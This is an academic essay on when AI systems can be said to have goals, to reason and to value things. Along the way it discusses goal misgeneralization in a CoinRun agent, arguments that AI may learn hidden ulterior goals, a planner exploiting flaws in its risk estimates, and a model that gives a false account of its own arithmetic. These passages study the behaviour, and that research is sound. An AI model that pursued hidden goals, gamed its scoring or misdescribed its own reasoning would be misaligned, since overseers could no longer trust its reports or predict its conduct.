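*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system, penalising complexity. A device hypothesis links the system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent hypothesis specifies something the system is trying to optimise and derives its outputs from that. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. But describing AlphaGo's go-playing network as a device would require listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple.

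Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact by multiplying the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observations' probabilities under each. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between agents and devices as classes. Within each class, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe can get a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so hypotheses with longer descriptions start with less weight.

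Suppose we compare one agent hypothesis with one device hypothesis, and the prior odds against the agent are 2<sup>20</sup> to 1, about a million to one. At each step, the agent hypothesis gives what the system actually does a probability of 0.9, and the device hypothesis gives it 0.5. After *n* steps the odds on the agent are

2<sup>−20</sup> × (0.9 / 0.5)<sup>*n*</sup> = 2<sup>−20</sup> × 1.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

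| Steps observed | Odds on the agent | Probability of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 24 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 30 | 43 | 98% |

If the system has two options at each step, the unexpected one has a probability of 0.1 under the agent hypothesis. Each time the system chooses that option, the odds in favor of the hypothesis are divided by five, which cancels the gain from almost three successful predictions.

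The trivial utility function does badly in this comparison. Listing 30 choices between two options takes about 30 bits, so a goal that simply copies the behaviour has a prior probability of about 2<sup>−30</sup>. It predicts all 30 choices perfectly, but overall it does only as well as a device that picks at random, which gives the same sequence a probability of 2<sup>−30</sup>.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. Under the agent hypotheses, it has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. The scores below measure how improbable the triangle's path is under each class of hypothesis, so lower is better. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring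 class by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favour the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to 1. A goal can therefore be the better explanation of a system's behaviour even when the system isn't good at reaching it.

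The answer depends heavily on which hypotheses are compared, though. On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch goals. An agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1 and a device scored 64.5, where lower is better, but an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3. One could also say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but the list of possible goals included only balloons. The method also gives a 92% probability that the random walker is a device, although the walker doesn't react to anything.

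Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. If the devices include every possible computer program, some will search for the best way to reach a goal. Any agent can then also be described as a device, which adds at most the length of the search program to its description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute, but they then have to penalise agents more heavily too, or everything may look like an agent. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

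### How much a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take the other way out and choose outcomes that don't include the system's own actions. They then ask how much better a goal predicts the system than chance does. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. They proceed as follows:

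1. Choose a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for any level of competence while assuming as little else as possible.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does, and subtract the score of pure guessing.

The result is its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG ("entropy" here measures randomness):

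MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π′(*D* | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log (1 / |dom(*D*)|) ) ].

π is the system's actual policy, and π′ is one of the policies from the second step. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the system's actual behavior.

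The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system for an outcome it can't affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the MEG.

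A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of having it, because a perfect avoider is as predictable as a perfect seeker. This is another example of Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. That fits our intuitions, but it assumes that a system wants what it reliably gets.

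The comparison with chance also makes it easier to score highly on MEG than in the contest between agents and devices. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one would get the highest possible score for keeping the room at the right temperature, even though treating it as a simple reflex would predict its behavior equally well.

If we don't know the goal, we can search over many utility functions and keep the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the system has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they made the region larger, the known goal's score fell, because more policies would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence that the system was pursuing that goal. The search still found a utility function with a high score, because the system always headed for the nearest squares of the region.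 The narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it had optimised.

MEG can also score a means at least as highly as the end it serves. If the mouse's choices affect its nutrition only through whether it gets the cheese, it must score at least as high for getting cheese as for being well fed, even if being well fed is all it wants. Only a situation in which the mouse could get one without the other could show which it wanted. MacDermott and colleagues admit a related weakness. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system normally meets, so a goal may score well only because it coincides with the real one in those situations.

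### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated two such goals in an experiment reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The network received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward.

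In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network learned to get there competently, which was consistent with a goal of either collecting the coin or reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the character often missed it and carried on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the character typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

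An observer who made the natural assumption that a network's goal is whatever its trainers rewarded would have predicted the wrong behavior. The network kept its skill at getting past obstacles and used it to go to the wrong place, so it wasn't simply bad at the game.

Langosco and colleagues found that networks went wrong less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough to make the network go for coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network also learned to pursue the coin when it kept learning in the altered levels, without any information about rewards there.

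The altered levels can show whether the network was heading for the coin or the end of the level, but they can't distinguish the end of the level from other goals. The network might have been heading for the wall, or it might have had no destination and just kept moving right. We could test these possibilities with a level that bends back to the left, or one with a wall halfway along and a way around it, though any single test would rule out only some goals.

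*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts a definition from Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. This suggests a more general test. The test is hard to apply to the CoinRun network because the obvious way to teach the network something new is to train it further, which may also change its goal. If it then chases coins in new levels, that doesn't show that coins were its goal before the extra training.

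### Goals as parts and goals as patterns

The network may already have had the wrong goal before anyone moved the coin, in which case the altered levels revealed an objective somewhere inside it. Or it may have learned a set of habits, which we summarize by saying "it wants to reach the end."

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish goal realism from goal reductionism. The goal realist thinks a system's goal explains its behaviour and is more fundamental than that behaviour. On one version, the system has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery for achieving goals, so someone could change the goal in the slot and the same machinery would pursue the new one. The goal reductionist thinks the system has learned responses to various situations, and that we call some patterns in those responses goals.

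Belrose and Pope were disputing the argument that AI systems will probably learn to hide ulterior goals because so many possible goals would lead them to do so. Their main objection was to that way of counting possibilities, so Belrose later called their case against realism "an argument in the alternative". That case still matters in its own right and has three main parts.

The first argument is that a goal slot is inefficient. A system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

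This is a good reason not to expect a goal slot in a network that plays only CoinRun. It is a weaker reason for a system that must do thousands of different tasks, because one general method of searching for plans may take less room than a separate set of habits for each task. Ordinary chess programs show that goal slots are possible. Many have one part that scores positions and another that searches for moves leading to high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will look for ways to lose.

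Their second argument is that we may learn little about what a system does from its inner objective, even when we can find one. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Although it would be natural to say that this planner wants to avoid lawsuits, they think that if it considered an enormous number of plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to choose a plan to hack its own scoring system, because nothing in its training examples would give such a plan an especially low estimate.

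A realist can reply that the planner's objective was to choose the plan with the lowest estimate, not to avoid lawsuits, and that it chose that plan every time. This seems right, but a realist who says it concedes a good deal to Belrose and Pope. Someone who finds a part labelled "lawsuit risk" still has to test what that part responds to and how the rest of the system uses it. The objective is also much narrower than a person's desire for low scores, because the planner only chooses among the plans it receives.

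The third argument concerns evolution. Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies aims at flies or at small black dots. If nearly all the dots are flies, the frog eats equally well either way, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that the frog has no inner goal with such precise content. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

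CoinRun shows why this reply isn't enough. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were as hard to tell apart in training as flies and dots are in the frog's case, but they predicted different behaviour once someone moved the coin. A reductionist can accept this by counting what the system *would* do in other situations as part of its behaviour. On that view, the pattern already existed during training, though nobody had seen all of it. Some differences may still be untestable. A frog that snaps at a black pellet may have been aiming at dots, or aiming at flies and made a mistake.

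Belrose and Pope also suggest that anyone who thinks higher-level things reduce to lower-level ones should be a reductionist about goals. This doesn't follow in the sense they need, which is that goals reduce to patterns in behavior. Temperature reduces to the motion of molecules, but it is a state of the gas, not a pattern in how thermometers behave. Goals might similarly reduce to mechanisms inside a network. Belrose and Pope count Dennett as a goal reductionist, which is right insofar as he thinks goals are patterns, though he thinks the patterns are real.

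### Separating goals from ability and belief

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) therefore measure goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They use four main tasks that require several abilities at once, and judge each model relative to its own capabilities.

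In an invented example, two models each build the tallest possible tower from a set of blocks in 50% of attempts. The first often makes mistakes even when asked only to measure blocks or only to stack them, and these mistakes are enough to explain its failures. The second does both tasks almost perfectly on their own, but when it has to build a tower, it measures only a few blocks and guesses the heights of the rest. The second model is therefore less goal-directed, even though the two perform equally well.

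Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed, meaning that the models sometimes performed worse than their abilities allowed. Their method addresses part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by separately measuring how well a system can plan and act. But it relies on models trying their best on the smaller tasks. A model that was also careless on those would seem less capable, and therefore more goal-directed, than it was.

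A system can also fail because it has false beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that misses its destination in a grid but moves sensibly given where it thinks things are. An observer who knows only the real grid will underrate how goal-directed the agent is. The researchers used linear and non-linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model, to read a map of the grid from its activations before it began to reason in words. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on that map. They also looked for plans in its activations.

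This gives an interpreter evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on first guessing its desires. Suppose the real goal is to the north, but the map in the model's activations puts it to the east, and the model goes east. Its behaviour alone suggests that it is confused or wants something else. With the map, we can explain the move as a sensible attempt to reach the goal.

The explanation depends on the model using the map, and the model may not use what the probe detects. A test like the one Li and colleagues ran on Othello-GPT could check this. Researchers would move the goal on the model's internal map, leave the real grid unchanged, and see where the model goes. If it takes a sensible route to the new location from many starting points and around different obstacles, "it was heading for the goal" would explain its behavior much better than a habit of moving in one direction.

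## What reasoning requires beyond the right sequence of states

If a model heads east because its internal map puts the goal there, the move makes sense given the map, but the model may not have worked out where to go. The map might just trigger the move, much as the smell of soup can remind someone of their grandmother. It does not seem to be enough for reasoning that one state causes another that happens to fit it, and philosophers disagree about what else is required.

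### Beliefs that cause beliefs

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from an ordinary case. He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. By "inference" he means this kind of reasoning, in which someone starts with some beliefs and then adds new ones or gives up old ones. It takes little effort, but it is conscious and voluntary, unlike the automatic processing that lets us see which of two objects is further away.

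The beliefs about rain cause the belief about the streets, but causation isn't enough for inference. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer the second from the first.

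One thought can lead to another without any inference, even when there is no detour like the one through the coffee. Boghossian also describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly and because of its content, but he hasn't inferred that there is suffering from the fact that he is having fun.

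The depressive's thoughts are linked by association. Shea points out in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that the word "salt" may make someone think of pepper, but a cook won't add pepper just because the recipe calls for salt. Calculation by rote is different from association. A child who knows her tables by heart can answer "fifty-four" to "nine sixes" without working anything out. Shea takes a similar case from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which someone understands every line of a proof but can't see why one line follows from those before it. A teacher could drill him to write the next line anyway, and he would then move reliably from truths to another truth with no sense of why it was true.

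### How form can keep track of truth

The computational account of inference, which Jerry Fodor defended, explains much of this without requiring the thinker to have any view about what follows from what. Its central idea, as Shea describes it, is that a system's representations can cause one another in ways that fit their meanings.

Suppose a machine stores sentences as strings of marks. Whenever it finds a string of the form "if P then Q" and another string that matches P mark for mark, it writes Q. Given "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained", it writes "the streets are wet". The machine only compares shapes, so the meaning of "rain" plays no part in the process. Yet the rule it follows, which logicians call modus ponens, never leads from true sentences to a false one, so the machine preserves truth by responding only to the form of the sentences.

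The same rule of inference works for any subject. Boghossian says that, given the premises that a certain space-time is a Malament-Hogarth space-time and that no Malament-Hogarth space-time has a Cauchy surface, he would happily infer that it has no Cauchy surface, even if he knew very little about either concept. The depressive has no such general rule, since his thought about fun leads to a thought about suffering because of their particular contents, and other thoughts of the same form wouldn't lead to anything similar.

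Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use Shea's terms to distinguish two kinds of transition between states. A content-specific transition depends on particular contents, as when a model completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". A transition that is not content-specific follows the same procedure whatever the contents are. Block's conversation machine contains only stored replies to particular sequences of words, so on this account it doesn't reason, however sensible its replies are.

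Some philosophers think reasoning requires more than a general procedure. Millière and Buckner describe the "bare inferential transitions" proposed by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, which also require representations with sentence-like parts and a logical rule geared towards preserving truth. Buckner's own, much more permissive account allows an animal to reason with something like a mental map, using similarities and rules of thumb that suit its environment.

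Bad reasoning is a problem for an account based on logical rules. Suppose someone believes that the streets are wet if it rained, sees that they are wet, and concludes that it must have rained. This is bad reasoning, because a street-cleaning lorry could have wet them, but it is still reasoning. The account excludes it if only truth-preserving rules count, but if any formal rule counts, the account includes a machine that writes "not P" whenever it finds "P". A defender could say that the rule only has to aim at truth, but would then need to explain what gives it that aim.

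### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian explains the difference with his taking condition, according to which someone who infers a conclusion takes the premises to support it and draws the conclusion because of this. The man who forgot about the lorry makes an inference, though a mistaken one, because he takes the wet streets to prove that it rained. The depressive makes no inference, since he doesn't take his having fun to support anything about suffering.

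Boghossian's main argument is that reasoning is something we do, with the aim of finding out what our beliefs support. He also thinks the condition explains the difference between deductive and inductive inference. A scientist needn't worry if someone points out that her premises only make her conclusion likely, but a mathematician who thought he had a proof should, because the two took their premises to give different kinds of support.

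Boghossian also argues from inferences that seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the Peano axioms, which are basic assumptions about whole numbers, but no ordinary person could infer it from them in one step. He thinks this is because no ordinary person could take the axioms to support the theorem without the proof.

The condition doesn't solve the problem of the coffee stain. Boghossian accepts that taking the premises to support the conclusion must itself cause the conclusion "in the right way", but he doesn't claim to say what that way is.

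### Carroll's regress

The simplest version of the taking condition says that taking the premises to support the conclusion is believing that they do. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise that shows why this is risky. Applied to the rain example, it starts with these statements:

- A: It rained last night.
- B: If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
- Z: The streets are wet.

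The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles asks him to accept D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z is true. They can go on like this forever, with the Tortoise accepting each new statement but never concluding Z.

The machine that writes Q doesn't have this problem, because its rule is part of its mechanism and not another sentence on its list. If an engineer replaced the mechanism with a stored description of the rule, the machine would have the same problem as the Tortoise.

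The taking condition threatens to bring the regress back. If the thinker has to believe C, and C is one of his premises, then he must also believe D, that A, B and C together support Z, and so on. Boghossian therefore agrees that C can't be a premise. C might instead be a background belief, but Boghossian then needs to say how a background belief differs from a premise. The natural answer is that a thinker bases the conclusion only on the premises, but basing a conclusion on premises is what Boghossian was trying to explain.

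Treating the taking as a belief also seems to demand too much of children. Boghossian imagines a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. He thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. The boy seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another.

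Boghossian considers several other ways of understanding the condition. One is that someone infers a conclusion from some premises if she would give those premises as her reasons when asked. He replies that her answer could be very good evidence of what led her to the conclusion, but it can't make it true that the premises led her there.

Explaining reasoning as following a rule of inference can lead to a regress. Consider someone whose rule is to answer every email as soon as it arrives. To apply it, she seems to need to know the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and infer that she must answer it. If following a rule always requires an inference, and every inference requires following a rule, she can never begin. An unconscious mechanism could apply the rule for her, but Boghossian thinks that she wouldn't then be doing the reasoning herself.

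Boghossian later became more hopeful. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he suggests that in the most basic cases the thinker has an intuition that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so she doesn't need to infer this. Her taking the premises to support the conclusion can then guide her without a further inference, as a tennis player's general intention to return balls on her left with a backhand guides her strokes. He thinks it does so tacitly in quick inferences like the one about rain, just as people who have learned the rules for operating a phone go on following them while thinking about something else.

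### Rules that seem right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, agrees that to reason is to follow a rule, but thinks that a disposition can explain what following a rule is. Suppose you say "125" in one case because you picked a number at random, and in another because someone asked you for 68 plus 57. You may be acting on a disposition in both cases, but in the second your answer also seems right to you, relative to the rule of addition.

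For Broome, "seeming right" is an attitude that recognises the possibility of correction, and it need not involve any particular feeling. You are disposed to give up your answer if you check it and it no longer seems right, whereas a random choice gives you nothing to check. A child who has learned her tables by heart may answer automatically, but she can still be following the rule of multiplication if she is ready to check "nine sixes are fifty-four" by taking 6 from 60.

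Broome's account allows for bad reasoning, because a mistake can seem right to the person who makes it. It also avoids a regress, since the disposition causes the conclusion without a further inference. Unconscious processes determine what seems right, but Broome says reasoning is still something we do, just as someone signs a letter even though unconscious processes control her precise finger movements. He even thinks the account satisfies Boghossian's condition, because someone with the right disposition implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion.

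In *Broome on reasoning and rule-following*, Pettit objects that Broome hasn't answered the problem about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. People can add only numbers small enough for them to think about. Their dispositions fit the rule of addition, but also fit a rule that agrees with addition for all those numbers and gives different answers for larger ones. Their dispositions therefore don't seem to settle which rule they are following. The same question arises for a computer, so this problem doesn't by itself show that people reason and computers don't. It could show this if people had some grasp of a rule that didn't consist in their dispositions, and Boghossian is willing to allow that they might.

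### Doing without the taking condition

In a comment on the same paper, Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious rule-following won't satisfy the taking condition, but concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that we don't need the condition to understand inference.

*Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) examines the arguments for the condition and distinguishes taking premises to support a conclusion from merely treating them as if they did. Someone who walks onto a frozen lake treats the ice as thick enough to hold her, but she may not have thought about its thickness. Similarly, a reasoner may use her premises in a way that would be appropriate only if they supported her conclusion, without representing them as supporting it.

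Boghossian argues that nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms because nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem directly. Critics reply that this explains one impossibility by another. The reason nobody can take the axioms that way may be that there are limits to how irrational people can be. But those limits would also explain why nobody can make the inference, so the taking adds nothing to the explanation. The critics accept that a person can intend an inference to be deductive or inductive, but point out that people often reason with no view about whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely.

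It would be very odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that the horoscope gives no support to this conclusion. Some philosophers have argued that this is because anyone who makes the inference believes that there is support, and so has contradictory beliefs. McHugh and Way compare the horoscope case with believing something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it. That is just as odd, but it can't be because every belief comes with a further belief that there is a reason for it, since then nobody could believe anything without having infinitely many beliefs.

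They allow for weaker conditions in place of the taking condition. A reasoner might have to avoid taking the premises *not* to support the conclusion. She also commits herself to the claim that the premises support it, in the sense that her inference is defensible only if they do. People can be committed to things they have never considered, including many of the logical consequences of what they believe.

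This is a strong case against requiring every inference to include a thought about support. It doesn't explain what is missing from the depressive's train of thought, since he too may have no view about whether fun is evidence of suffering. McHugh and Way mention several possible answers, including that he isn't following a rule or isn't trying to work anything out, but they leave a full account for later.

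Shea suggests that a feeling of reliability accompanies inferences, which would explain why a conclusion can seem to follow before anyone has thought about why. Having this feeling falls between believing that the premises support the conclusion and having no awareness of that support. Shea stays neutral about whether every inference must come with such a feeling. Psychologists have found that people also have feelings of certainty and uncertainty about what they perceive and remember. These feelings roughly track how reliable a mental process is, and someone who feels uncertain is more likely to stop and look for more information. Animals and infants show similar signals even though they lack concepts such as belief and evidence.

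### What a purely functional system could meet

Most of these proposals describe something that a system's organisation could supply.

| What inference requires | Could functional organisation be enough? |
|---|---|
| Transitions that depend on form | Yes |
| Not taking the premises to lack support for the conclusion (McHugh and Way) | Yes, though a pocket calculator already meets this |
| A disposition to draw the conclusion and to give it up if a check goes against it (Broome) | Yes |
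| A feeling of reliability (Shea) | Yes for the signal and its effects; disputed for the feeling |
| A belief or tacit state about support (Boghossian) | Yes, if such states are themselves functional |
| Responsibility for reasoning well or badly (Boghossian) | Disputed |

Philip Pettit, as Boghossian quotes him, argued in 2007 that a simple robot can't reason because it can't ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and then let the answer affect what it believes. This requirement excludes some machines, but an engineer could build one that represents its own stored sentences, tests them for consistency and removes one when they conflict. Someone might deny that the machine really asks itself anything, but would then have to say what asking involves beyond these steps.

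Boghossian's 2018 argument rules out machines more directly. He is interested in inference as something we can hold the thinker responsible for. Digestion can go well or badly, but nobody is directly responsible for it, because we don't control it. He says we don't hold machines responsible for their inferences either, though we may blame their designers or users.

Boghossian applies the same standard to animals. When a predator approaches its nest, the piping plover lures it away by pretending to have a broken wing. If the plover learns that a particular animal is harmless, it stops doing this when that animal approaches. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the plover combines what it sees with what it remembers. Boghossian doubts that the plover could have chosen to do otherwise, so he doubts that it infers anything in his sense.

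People don't hold machines responsible, but this shows something about machines only if people are right. If the necessary control is the ability to revise a way of reasoning in response to criticism, a functional system could have it. If control requires something that no functional organisation can supply, we would need a reason to think that humans have it. Boghossian also says that he is choosing the notion of inference that matters for judging people's rationality. He allows that transitions sensitive to content may be all we mean by "inference" in animals and machines. So he and Kornblith can agree about how the plover works and still disagree about whether to call what it does inference.

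### Whether language models only match patterns

A language model's training objective does not fully describe what the model does. Critics often say that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, and they sometimes argue that because the models learn to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all they do. This inference, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", also ignores fine-tuning.

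Another version of the claim is that models repeat memorised text, rather like Block's machine. They do memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that wasn't in their training data, and their capacity for memorisation is limited.

A more careful critic says models succeed on problems close to their training examples and fail on others. The main evidence comes from studies, many from 2023 and 2024, in which researchers made trivial changes to familiar problems and the models' performance collapsed. For example, models that could solve advanced math problems failed on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. This suggests they were responding to the familiar wording.

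But knowing that a system matches patterns doesn't settle whether it reasons. The machine that applies modus ponens also matches a pattern, namely "P, and if P then Q". The answer depends on whether the pattern involves particular words or a form that any words could fill. People use both kinds of pattern. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models in 2024. These errors show that familiar content can interfere with logic, but a system that makes them may still have some capacity for logic.

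Looking inside a model can help show whether it reached an answer through an intermediate step or only recalled a stored link. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas as an intermediate step, rather than simply using a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The representation of Texas therefore helped produce the original answer, and the model could use a representation of another state in the same way.

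The link from Texas to Austin is still a fact about Texas in particular, but the way the model combines two facts is more general. It uses the result of the first step to find the second fact. Boghossian uses his belief that the streets are wet in a similar way when he decides which shoes to wear.

Millière and Buckner describe a clearer example of a general procedure. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the values of variables in short programs. If a program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, finding *c* means following the chain back to 7. By changing the network's activations, the researchers showed that how it passed information along such chains depended on the program's structure, not on the particular variables or values. The network used shallow shortcuts early in training and developed this general method later. Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case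 of computation that isn't content-specific, but they leave open whether the network's representations are enough like sentences to meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter standard.

That network was trained on a formal task, and models trained on ordinary text are messier. Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence that such models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge about the world stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with that knowledge. This suggests that these models do more than match familiar wording, but don't always use the general method when it applies.

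Othello-GPT shows that a system can represent the right things without working them out by one consistent procedure. Later research suggests that it builds its internal representation of the board from many separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict. On Buckner's permissive account, this might still be a modest kind of reasoning, provided that the rules generalise to new games, but someone who thinks reasoning requires logical rules would probably disagree.

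### When a model writes out its reasoning

Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the model's input, so it can solve problems that need more successive steps than one pass through its layers allows. Working on paper helps people in a similar way.

When a person proves something on paper, she normally uses each line to reach the next. A model may not use its written steps this way. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logical validity of the steps can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Writing more text can therefore help a model even if it doesn't follow the argument in that text. Researchers can test whether a model follows the argument by changing one step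 and checking whether the later steps and the answer change accordingly.

A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that when their model added two numbers such as 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, the model output a description of the usual school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

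The false explanation doesn't show that the model failed to calculate. Boghossian argued that the reasons a person gives are only evidence of what led her to a conclusion, and Kornblith points out that people are often misled when they reflect on their own thinking. But the explanation counts against saying that the model inferred the total in Boghossian's sense, since he is concerned with reasoning in which the thinker is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others.

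Broome's account requires the model to be ready to correct its mistakes, but not to describe its method correctly. Researchers can test this readiness by asking a model to check its conclusions on many subjects, including both conclusions that follow from their premises and conclusions that don't. If the model gives up the faulty conclusions and keeps the sound ones, its behaviour fits Broome's description of following a rule. If it gives up both equally often, it may only have learned to change its answer when questioned.

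## What valuing requires beyond consistent choice

A system can reason well about how to get something without caring whether it gets it. Even if it always picks one outcome over another, it may not value that outcome more. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an example in a 1971 paper, the "unwilling addict", who hates his addiction but keeps taking the drug.

The addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but the craving always wins. Suppose he takes the drug when he could eat, eats when he could sleep, and takes the drug when he could sleep. These choices form a consistent ranking with the drug at the top, and anyone who knows the ranking can predict what he will do tonight. But the drug isn't what he cares about most. Four things that usually go together come apart in him:

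- His preference ordering, in the sense that matters here, is the ranking that fits his choices. It puts the drug first.
- His desires are the states that move him to act. He has a strong desire for the drug and a weaker one to stay off it.
- He judges that taking the drug is bad.
- He values his health and his family, and he doesn't value the drug.

A person can also judge that something is valuable without valuing it. For example, someone may sincerely judge that opera is a great art and feel nothing when the local opera house closes.

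### Wanting to want

Frankfurt describes the addict's trouble as a conflict between levels of desire. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, a second-order desire as a desire to have some other desire, and a second-order volition as a wish for a particular desire to be one's will. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition in favour of his desire to abstain. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same cravings but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

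A second-order desire can exist without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to make him take it.

Frankfurt was explaining what a person is and when the will is free. In 1989, David Lewis used a similar idea to explain valuing as desiring to desire. The addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. Frankfurt's doctor does desire to desire the drug, but only for what he can learn from the craving, so the account works better if valuing means wanting to have a desire for its own sake.

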